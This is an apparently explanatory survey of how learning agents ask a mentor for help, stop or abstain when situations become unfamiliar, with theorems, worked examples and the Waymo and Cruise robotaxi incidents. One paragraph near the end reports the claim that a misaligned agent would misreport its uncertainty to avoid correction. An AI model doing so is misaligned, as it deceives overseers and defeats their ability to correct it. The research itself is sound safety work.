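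Needing a batch in advance seriously limits an agent that must act at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system can sometimes check its decisions afterwards, for instance by reviewing a day's images for offensive content. Such a review is less useful when the damage is already done, as when a robot has broken a vase. The agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next, so abstaining in one situation could change the distribution from which the batch came.

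## Asking a person or another system to decide

A detector can warn an agent against its trained action without identifying a better one, and in some environments the agent has no safe way to find a better one by itself. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, one action leads to Heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step gives a reward of 0.

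Two versions of the problem can differ only in which action is the good one. An agent that can't tell them apart must pick the first action with the same probability *p* in both. Over *T* steps, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)(*T* − 1) in one version and *p*(*T* − 1) in the other. Whatever *p* is, at least one of these losses is (*T* − 1)/2 or more. With one answer from a mentor, the agent would avoid the whole loss.

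Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some papers reset the agent periodically or assume that every state has a path back. Others judge the agent only on how well it acts in the situation its earlier mistakes have left it in. By that standard, an agent permanently stuck in a bad state counts as successful, because no other action there would earn more.

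### A model of asking for help

In an earlier paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. At each step *t*, the agent sees an input *x_t* and either chooses an action *y_t* or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action π^m(*x_t*) and takes it. The payoff μ_t(*x_t*, *y_t*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all *T* steps, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

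R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t)

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers alone. This reflects real life, where people see whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was.

A good algorithm should bring both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks towards zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. The requirement on regret is stricter than in ordinary online learning, where only the *average* loss per step has to approach zero. An agent whose extra risk per step was 1/√*T* would meet that weaker requirement, but at *T* = 10,000 it would run a 1% risk of catastrophe 10,000 times and almost certainly cause one. Here the *total* extra risk has to approach zero, so the average extra risk per step must shrink faster than 1/*T*. An agent with a longer deployment therefore has to be more cautious from the start.

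The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Both terms on the left are payoffs in situation *x*, one from the mentor's action for *x* and the other from the action the mentor would choose in *x′*. If *L* is 0.1 and the mentor has given advice in a kitchen 0.2 units away from *x*, reusing that advice in *x* changes the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.02.

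This is a form of smoothness, but it depends on the mentor as well as the environment. Near a cliff, a mentor who turns back one metre from the edge has advised "forward" only at points at least a metre away, so the condition can hold with *L* at about 1 per metre. If the mentor walks on until one centimetre from the edge, *L* must be at least 100 per metre, because reusing advice from a centimetre away can be fatal. Advice from a mentor who leaves a wider margin is therefore safer to reuse, even at the same cliff.

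### What it takes to ask less often

An agent that asks its mentor at every step does exactly as well as the mentor, even without smoothness. The assumptions become necessary when the agent has to ask less and less often, and local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking tends to zero has a worst-case regret that tends to 1, which means that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

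The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The risk peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the borders, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Asking which action is safe in one section therefore doesn't help identify the safe action in any other.

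Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, with *L* = 1. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 times can learn about no more than a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One version requires the family to have a finite VC dimension and the inputs to be spread out rather than concentrated on a few hand-picked points. The other allows an adversary to choose the inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an ideal learner makes over a sequence of any length if it sees the right answer after every step. This requirement is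 demanding, because even rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some threshold", which have a VC dimension of only 1, have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm gives a weight to each of a finite set of candidate policies that approximate the family. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation is, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
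2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that the candidate proposes.
3. It looks for the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose *that same action*. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks and records the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the harm each time they differ. Both limits are needed. The threshold can shrink with *T* fast enough for the total harm to vanish, but slowly enough for requests to become rare.

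The third step differs from most of the detectors in the previous section, which check only whether the situation is familiar. Suppose the coffee robot has seen many kitchens with vases, and the mentor always moved the arm around the vase. If a candidate policy would reach straight across, the robot will ask even though the kitchen is familiar, because the mentor has never endorsed that action in a similar situation.

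### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing useful, so the 2025 paper extends the guarantee to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment that never resets and where the agent's actions determine what happens next. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each chooses its own actions from there. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is *T* − 1.

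Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts. Action-based regret is what the agent loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the agent meets. State-based regret is what it loses by reaching worse situations than the mentor would have. The performance difference lemma accounts for state-based losses through long-run values, whereas this split uses only immediate rewards and bounds how much the agent's situations can differ from the mentor's.

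The algorithm needs no change. It never uses payoffs, so its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. For one such function, the "catastrophe" can be any drift away from the situations the mentor would have reached. An agent that is safe under all of these functions must stay close to the mentor's path, so it earns nearly the mentor's reward. The total regret is at most *T* + 1 times a bound on the extra risk in the simpler problem. Because that bound tends to zero, the regret per step does too.

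The convergence may be extremely slow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on average regret and on the rate of asking both shrink as

T^(−1/(2n+2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, halving the bounds takes 16 times as many steps. With ten dimensions, it takes about four million times as many. These are upper limits and a real agent might do better, but a camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Part of the reason is that the agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that initial training data would improve the bounds significantly. The theorem therefore says little about how many questions a policy that is already well trained would need.

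They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones. It must also observe everything relevant, so it would not ask again after the household switched to decaffeinated coffee, a change it can't see.

Besides smoothness, the theorem requires that the mentor's policy stay fixed and that its old answers remain nearly as safe as new ones. The payoffs may vary from step to step.

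### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that needs no measure of distance between situations. It has a list of possible worlds and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It considers only the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, and picks the policy whose lowest expected return across those worlds is highest.

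For example, the coffee robot might assign a probability of 60% to a world with a sturdy vase, 30% to one with a fragile vase, and 10% to one where its arm is out of alignment. Reaching straight for the mug is worth 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in these worlds, and going around the vase is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0. If β is 80%, the robot considers only the two vase worlds and goes around, because the worst-case value is 0.5 rather than 0.2. If β is 95%, it also considers the world with the misaligned arm. Both options then have a worst-case value of 0, so the robot lets the mentor act.

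The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It samples one possible world and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn there. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20% chance of deferring. Because the margin is random, the agent keeps some chance of learning from the mentor even when the likely gain is small.

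Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and its probability of deferring tends to zero. They also bound the chance that the agent ever causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad:

P(the agent causes the event first) ≤ (1 − β) / w_E

Here *w_E* is the initial probability of a world that matches the real one exactly until the event occurs, then yields no reward. As long as the agent considers that world, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. If *w_E* is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at first, which would make the agent more confident of the true world and reduce this difficulty.

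This agent can also outperform its mentor, because it observes rewards. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. The agent that learns only from a mentor's answers has no evidence of which action is better.

Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantees require the true environment to be on the agent's list of possible environments. That environment needn't be smooth, and it may change over time, but only in a pattern the agent already considers possible. The guarantees don't limit how long the agent may take to reach the promised performance, and in a rich environment nobody could compute its choices.

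### Asking before it is too late

A mentor can only choose among the actions still available when the agent asks for help. If the agent waits until its next action looks dangerous, there may be no good actions left.

Suppose the coffee robot can ask a mentor to take over either now, from a metre away, or later, when its arm is wedged behind the vase. The mentor would succeed 95% of the time now but only 50% of the time later. Once the arm is wedged, the trained policy would succeed 20% of the time. Asking lowers the robot's score by 0.1. If the robot follows a rule based only on the present step, it doesn't ask from a metre away because it detects no danger there. It asks once the arm is wedged, because asking is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 for continuing alone. Asking from a metre away would have been worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

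An early request may be unnecessary, because the trouble may never arrive. If *h* is the chance that the arm will get wedged and the trained policy otherwise always succeeds, waiting is worth (1 − *h*) + 0.4*h*. This falls below 0.85 when *h* exceeds 25%, so above that risk the robot should ask now.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez based sequential learning to defer, a method for medical decisions, on this comparison. At each step, the method estimates whether handing over now would lead to a better long-term outcome than waiting one more step, allowing for the option of handing over later. It needs a model of how the patient's condition will develop under the trained policy, so early deferral relies on stable cues, and the estimate of *h* could be badly wrong in an unfamiliar environment. Recoverability also affects the decision. If the mentor could always free the arm without harm, the robot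 would lose little by waiting.

### A language model as the mentor

In most experiments, the mentor is another program. Monteiro and colleagues used language models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to advise a trained policy in FrozenLake. The agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole, and earns a reward of 1 if it arrives and 0 otherwise. With each request for advice, the language model received the positions of the agent and the goal, the contents of the squares one and two steps away in each direction, and the action that the trained policy suggested.

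When the maps were 8 × 8 in both training and testing, the policy received a reward of 0.79 on its own. When it could consult the smallest language model, it did so at 59% of steps, but the model changed the policy's action in only 0.13% of those consultations, and the reward stayed at 0.79. A model with three billion parameters chose a different action more often, and the reward fell to 0.71.

The researchers then moved policies trained on 8 × 8 maps to smaller ones. This table gives the average reward over 100 episodes:

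| Map | Policy alone | With 1.5B model | With 14B model | With 32B model | With 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The trained policy was almost useless on these maps, so replacing its actions could do little harm. But a larger mentor was not always better, since the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

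On the smaller maps, the agent consulted the language model at 100% of steps in every configuration, although Monteiro and colleagues describe the method as selective. The experiment is good evidence that a capable mentor can rescue a failing policy, but it doesn't show that the agent could identify when it needed help. The trained policy's contribution on these maps is also unclear, because the reported trials of language models acting alone used maps of the original sizes. Those trials therefore don't establish the paper's claim that neither part succeeds alone on the smaller maps.

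An agent that asks for help selectively in a new environment must learn when to ask without practising there. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, YRC-Bench. The agent must decide at each step whether to act or let an expert act, but it can't interact with the expert during training. This restriction is realistic, because a company can hardly keep specialists available for millions of training steps. It also means the agent must judge its own weaknesses without having seen whether the expert does better.

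### Asking when several options remain

A robot can also ask a person to choose from a short list. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. The language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo discards the improbable steps, and the robot acts if one step remains and asks the person if several do.

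The threshold for discarding options comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable probabilities into a guarantee. Designers collect *N* example situations in which they know the right option. For each example *i*, they compute a score

s_i = 1 − (probability given to the right option)

To keep the right option in at least a share 1 − ε of cases, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, called *q*. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. With 99 examples and a target of 85%, *q* is the 85th lowest score.

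Suppose *q* is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the language model gives 0.9 to moving around the vase, the robot keeps only that option and goes ahead. If the model gives 0.55 to moving around the vase and 0.35 to lifting it out of the way, the robot keeps both options and asks. The guarantee holds even if the language model is overconfident, because the designers measured its overconfidence when they collected the scores.

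The guarantee holds on average over situations drawn from the same source as the examples. It may not cover a home with objects unlike any in the examples, where the language model may give a wrong option a confidence of 0.9 and the robot may not ask for help. KnowNo therefore handles ambiguity well in situations like those its designers sampled, but handling distribution shift is a different problem. The method also assumes that the right option is on the list and that the person picks it.

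### Mentors who are wrong and agents that don't ask

All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are worthless if the mentor is bad. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

Even a good mentor sometimes makes mistakes, and an agent that remembers answers can repeat them. If a tired owner once says "straight ahead" when the vase is in the way, a robot running the algorithm above would record the answer and could then treat the same action as safe in every similar situation. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the mentor follows a fixed policy. As a precaution, the robot could occasionally ask again about recorded answers, but this would require more requests.

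A mentor who acts safely but doesn't always choose the best action is less of a problem. Plaut and colleagues cite Kosoy's (2019) result that, in environments with a finite number of states, an agent can eventually do as well as the best policy if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

Asking a mentor "what would you do?" is safer than asking "may I do this?", although the second question is usually quicker to answer. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor asked for permission may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions when acting alone.

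The agent also needs an answer in time. The theorems assume an instant reply, but Plaut accepts that people may react too slowly. He proposes that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, for instance by doing nothing.

An agent may also have reasons not to ask. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its designer's, would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid being corrected. Plaut proposes training agents to remain uncertain about their true objective, so that asking for help serves their own purposes. Asking is not meant to catch a misaligned agent after deployment.

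A robot's incentive to ask depends on how sure it is of what the owner wants. Suppose it believes there is a 60% chance that the owner doesn't care about the vase. Reaching straight across is worth 1 if the owner doesn't care and −5 if the owner does, so its expected value is −1.4. Going around is worth 0 either way. If asking subtracts 0.1 and the robot then acts on the answer, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot asks. If it were certain the owner didn't care, it would expect 1 from reaching across and 0.9 from asking, so it would not ask. An agent that has confidently learned the wrong goal, like the one in CoinRun, can therefore fail to ask without intending to deceive anyone.

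### Many agents asking at once

Plaut argues that one person might be able to supervise many agents if the agents ask for help only when they need it, but accepts that this stops working above some ratio of agents to supervisors. A ratio that works on average can still fail, because a single change in the environment may make all the agents uncertain at the same time.

In December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out of action. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the outage caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some replies, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo didn't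 give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

Such a system can fail quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten human assistants, who can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On an ordinary day each car asks once every five hours, so there are 200 requests an hour and almost no waiting. During an outage, each moving car meets ten dark junctions an hour and asks at two of them. The queue grows until about 700 cars are standing still, when the 300 still moving make 600 requests an hour, as many as the assistants can answer. A new request then takes about 70 minutes to reach an assistant.

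Each car might be following Chow's rule correctly with the usual penalty for asking. But during an outage, the penalty should also include the longer wait that each request causes for every other car and the traffic held up behind the waiting car. If the cars asked at one junction in twenty instead of one in five, there would be at most 500 requests an hour and the assistants could keep up.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This replaces many separate requests with one answer for the whole fleet, which is possible because the requests were so similar and a good general answer already existed.

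The cars' environment was also fairly regular, since a dark traffic light is easy to recognize and treating the junction as a four-way stop is an established response. The number of junctions they crossed suggests that the trained action was often adequate, although Waymo doesn't report how many of those crossings followed a confirmation. Asking did harm mainly because help was scarce at the time.

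Besides affecting one another through their requests, some robotaxis were blocking others, as a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for remote assistants who handle each car separately. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

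Information about power failures won't help when something else confuses a whole fleet. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cause a similar surge of requests while also damaging roads and phone networks, so each car might need a different answer and some might be unable to send a request.

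## Stopping or falling back on a safe action

If a car cannot reach an assistant after an earthquake, the simplest thing it can do is abstain and use a fallback such as standing still. This works only if the car can detect when to stop and stopping is safe. Most of the theory concerns when to stop and assumes that stopping is safe.

### Stopping when candidate policies disagree

Demonstrations often fit several policies equally well, as with the coffee robot and the vase. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, use disagreement among such policies to decide when an agent should stop. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, takes an expert's demonstrations from a training environment and lists every candidate policy that matches all of them. The agent follows one of these, the base policy, and at each step compares its choice of action with those of a few others, called validators. It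 stops before the first step at which any validator chooses a different action.

Suppose three policies match every demonstration of making coffee on a clear worktop. The base policy always reaches straight ahead, validator A goes around anything tall, and validator B goes around anything breakable.

| Step | What the robot sees | Base policy | Validator A | Validator B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
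| 1 | An empty kettle | Fill it | Fill it | Fill it | Continue |
| 2 | A steel spoon in the arm's path | Straight | Straight | Straight | Continue |
| 3 | A low glass bowl in the arm's path | Straight | Straight | Around | Stop |

No demonstration included a spoon, so a detector of unfamiliar objects might have stopped the robot at step 2. SeqRejectron lets it continue because the policies agree about the spoon. With validator A alone, the robot would have hit the bowl. But adding validators without limit would make the robot stop too often, because each one may also disagree with the base policy in an ordinary kitchen.

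To choose the validators, the algorithm needs a second set of data that records the states the same expert passed through in the *new* environment, but not the expert's actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows what good drivers saw but not how they steered. The algorithm can use these records to find where the candidates would disagree. The records cover the right states because the agent follows the expert's path until it first chooses a different action.

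A few validators are enough because of a symmetry argument that doesn't depend on the task. If *K* validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool of candidates, the probability that the challenger disagrees with the base policy before any validator does is at most 1/(*K* + 1). With 19 validators, the bound is 5%. Goel and colleagues use game theory to turn this into a way of drawing validators that works on average against every candidate, including the one the expert follows.

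### What the stopping rule guarantees

The agent has to meet two requirements. Completeness means that it rarely stops in the training environment *M*:

Pr(the agent stops in M) ≤ ε

Soundness means that in the new environment *N*, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's by little, when the same stopping rule applies to both:

J_N(π, τ) − J_N(π*, τ) ≤ ε

Here *J* is the expected total cost up to the stopping time τ, π is the agent's policy and π* is the expert's. Neither requirement is useful without the other, because an agent could be perfectly sound by stopping at once or perfectly complete by never stopping.

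Suppose that there are *n* demonstrations, *n* records from the new environment and |Π| candidate policies, and that no run can cost more than *C*_max. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with high probability, leaving out constants and smaller factors,

stopping rate in M ≲ √(ln|Π| / n)

regret in N ≲ C_max · √(ln|Π| / n)

Quadrupling the data halves both bounds. Task length affects them only if longer tasks have a larger *C*_max or need more candidate policies. Applying Goldwasser's Rejectron separately at each of *H* steps would require about *H*² times as many trajectories. The constants are still large. With a million candidates, 100,000 trajectories of each kind and 95% confidence, the full theorem limits the stopping rate to about 4% and the regret to about 22% of *C*_max.

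The guarantee holds for any change in dynamics, such as roads turning to ice or motors losing half their power, and doesn't assume smoothness. But the expert must follow the same rule in both environments, and that rule must be among the candidates. If the best candidate differs from the expert in 1% of runs, another version of the theorem adds a term on the order of 10%. The need for expert trajectories is more restrictive, because someone competent must already have been recorded working in the new environment. The method therefore suits a move to another city better than an event that nobody has handled before.

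The guarantee also does not cover what happens after the agent stops. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway incurs the same regret as one that halts in a car park. The main theorem does not limit how often the agent stops in the new environment either, so the agent could stop on every run there and still be sound.

Goel and colleagues also analyse a version that counts later costs, in which an expert takes over when the agent stops. This protects against handing over from a hopeless position, but it requires an expert. Their experiment used this version in LunarLander, where the agent had learned in still air and then had to land in wind. The agent added up small differences between the base policy and three validators, and handed over when the total passed a threshold. At a suitable threshold, it rarely handed over in still air but often did in wind. The researchers chose the validators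 with a simpler heuristic than the one in the theorem. The test is encouraging about when to hand over, but it provides no evidence about stopping alone, and a spacecraft that stopped firing its engines would fall.

### Declining without learning anything

*Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent with no expert records from the new situations. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees a situation *x* and either commits to the trained policy or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining earns 0 and gives the agent no information. A situation's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. At the origin, the situation is fully familiar and committing has a positive expected reward.

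Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. Standard learning algorithms start by trying every action once, whatever the situation. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from familiar ones is infinite, that one trial can have an infinite expected loss.

They also prove that caution sometimes can't help. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation lies 1,000 units from the origin, and the smoothness constant *L* is 1. The trained policy might earn 1 in every round or lose 999 in every round. Trying it once risks losing 999, while never trying it may mean forgoing a total of 1,000. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can't find out which case it is in without risking a large loss.

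Between these extremes, their algorithm allows the agent to commit only within a distance of about ln *T* from the origin. Smoothness means that the reward there can't be much below −*L* ln *T*. With *L* = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the radius is 6.9 and the worst expected reward from a single commit is about −6.9. With a million rounds, the radius doubles to 13.8 and the worst expected reward to about −13.8, but the loss averaged over all rounds falls from about 0.0069 to 0.000014 per round.

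The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward from committing in each. It adds to this average an allowance for noise and another for variation within the cube. If the total is below zero, the agent abstains in that cube from then on. For example, an average of −3 with allowances of 2 and 0.5 gives a total of −0.5, so the agent abstains. If the average were −2, the total would be 0.5 and the agent would commit again. The agent therefore keeps trying the trained policy in fairly familiar situations until its average reward is clearly negative, and never tries it in very unfamiliar ones.

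The proof uses smoothness to limit the harm from the first commit in a cube and to let a few commits represent the whole cube. It also requires the situations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that past results in a cube predict future ones and the share of situations outside the region shrinks as the region grows. If the environment kept drifting away from the origin faster than the region expanded, the agent would eventually always abstain. Independence also excludes actions with lasting effects, such as knocking over a vase and leaving broken glass for the next round.

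Under these conditions, the expected total regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and *n* is the number of dimensions. The part before the plus sign covers losses from learning inside the region, and the part after it covers rewards that the agent forgoes outside. Ignoring logarithms, halving the learning loss per round takes 8 times as many rounds in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. The forgone rewards can also be large. If the share of situations beyond a distance *R* is 1/*R*, an agent with a million rounds refuses about 7% of them, even if the trained policy would have done well in every one.

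A longer deployment lets this agent take larger risks, whereas the agent that asked a mentor to avoid catastrophe had to be more cautious. Losses and gains are added together here, so enough later rounds can make up for any finite loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed *T*. Adding losses and gains together is reasonable for a robot that damages parcels, but not for one that could cause a fatal accident, because another ten years of work would not make the death acceptable.

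The earlier work on safe fallbacks that Liaw and Plaut review generally assumes that the harm in any one step has a known limit and that the fallback's average harm is below the allowed level by a known margin. The agent can use that margin to experiment. For example, if average harm must stay below 0.05 per step, the fallback causes 0.02 and an experiment causes at most 1, the agent can experiment in about 3% of steps.

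### Caution that emerges from uncertainty

In all these models, a designer specifies the safe action in advance. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tried to build an agent that would discover it. The agent saw handwritten digits and had eleven actions. Ten of them named a digit, earning a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The eleventh, which the researchers call "ask for help", always earned 0.25 but brought no help, so it served only as a fallback.

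They then showed the agent pictures of clothing. An ordinary network, trained to predict rewards, chose the safe eleventh action less than 2% of the time. Kang and colleagues found that networks drift towards average answers, which should have favoured the safe action here, because each digit earns only about 0.1 on average. But the network would miss the safe action if it overestimated the reward for just one of the ten digits.

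Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. In the most cautious version, the algorithm repeatedly drew 20 of them, found the one that predicted the lowest return for the current policy, and adjusted the policy to increase the return that network predicted. On a picture of a boot, the networks disagreed about the reward for each digit but all predicted about 0.25 for the eleventh action, so the policy learned to choose that action.

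When the algorithm computed a policy for one new image at a time, the agent chose the safe action for 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but only 2% of digits. Many of the letters on which it took a risk looked like digits, such as *o* and *s*. When the algorithm computed one policy for all the new images together, the figures fell to 29% for clothing and 6% for letters. The worst network was then the one with the lowest average predicted reward across thousands of images, and it might still predict a high reward for any particular image.

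The algorithm also needed enough ordinary training data to produce cautious behaviour. With only 1% of the digit images and some noise in the rewards, the networks did not learn that the eleventh action was reliable, and the cautious behaviour disappeared. It returned when the networks were trained on 10% of the images.

In a simple driving game, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road afterwards. Policies that guarded against the worst predictions drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while ordinary policies nearly always drove at full speed. No one had specified that slowing down was safe. However, the method assumes that the effects of the agent's actions on the next state are known, so the agent could learn to be cautious around a strange object but not on a slippery road.

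The image experiments measured how often the agent chose the safe eleventh action, but not whether choosing it increased the reward, because the researchers defined no rewards for the new images. The networks' agreement about this action came entirely from training on the digits. If the action had stopped working for pictures of clothing, the agent would have chosen it just as confidently.

### The Cruise collision

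A real fallback failed in this way in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car ran over her and stopped. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, states that the car did not detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

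Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the car made this manoeuvre. After a collision, the car would pull out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over. Cruise says its updated software would have kept the car still.

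Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The industry calls the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term only means a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should establish where everyone is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

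The car could also have waited for advice. Koopman reports that it stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. A pause of a few seconds would have let them see what had happened.

A cruder safeguard limited the harm. As the woman's body resisted the car's motion, one wheel began to spin, and the software stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software still had not recognized that anyone was there, but it could react to wheel slip without identifying a pedestrian.

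Ordinary driving would probably not have exposed the fault beforehand. According to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. The Los Angeles Times, in *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023), reports the company's estimate that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in five million miles is only 5–39%.

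One accident may not prove that pulling over does more harm than good in general, but that doesn't justify pulling over when the car has just hit something and lost track of a person nearby.

### What a fallback must satisfy

By Chow's rule, stopping is worthwhile if the fallback's expected loss after an alarm is lower than the trained action's. In the first row of the earlier worked example, carrying on after all 650 alarms leads to 120.5 failures. Suppose there is no mentor, and the delay from each stop is as bad as 0.1 failures, or 65 failures in total. Stopping is then worthwhile if the fallback itself causes fewer than 55.5 failures. If these all occur in the 160 unfamiliar situations with alarms, the fallback can fail in about a third of them and still be better than the trained action, which fails in 60%.

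A fallback therefore doesn't have to be completely safe, but the severity of its failures matters. If each one is ten times as bad as a failure of the trained action, stopping is worthwhile only if the fallback fails in less than about 3.5% of those unfamiliar situations. Designers can't estimate this failure rate from routine stops, so they need to test the fallback in the sort of situation that sets off the alarm, including when the agent has misunderstood what is happening.

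Such misunderstandings do less damage if the fallback depends little on information that may be wrong. The coffee robot can hold its arm still without seeing the vase, but it needs a clear path to return the arm to its stand. Cruise's software misjudged the collision and used that misjudgment to choose its next action, so its response was wrong too.

The fallback must also still be available when the alarm comes. In Haider's experiment with a moving box, stopping the robot arm could not have prevented most of the dangerous drops. A car on a motorway may need to start slowing down well before it reaches the last safe place to stop.

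The loss from stopping has to include the time until the agent resumes work. If a stationary robot loses 0.01 per step, it loses 1 over 100 steps, as much as in one ordinary failure. Because the robot learns nothing while stopped, it may have no more reason to restart after 100 steps than after one. It needs something else to make it restart, such as a change in the situation or a person who eventually comes to help.

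These conditions require less regularity in the environment than finding the right action does. The robot may be unable to predict what would happen if it touched an unfamiliar object, but it can still stop safely if objects on the worktop stay put when nobody touches them. Stopping in moving traffic may not be safe, because the surrounding vehicles keep moving.

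## Replacing the trained action with one the agent has worked out

A robot that stops safely while making coffee still hasn't finished the task. Without a mentor, it has to work out a better action itself, usually by estimating the value of each option and choosing the one with the highest estimate. This tends to go wrong even when the estimates are right on average, because the option with the highest estimate is often one the robot has overestimated.

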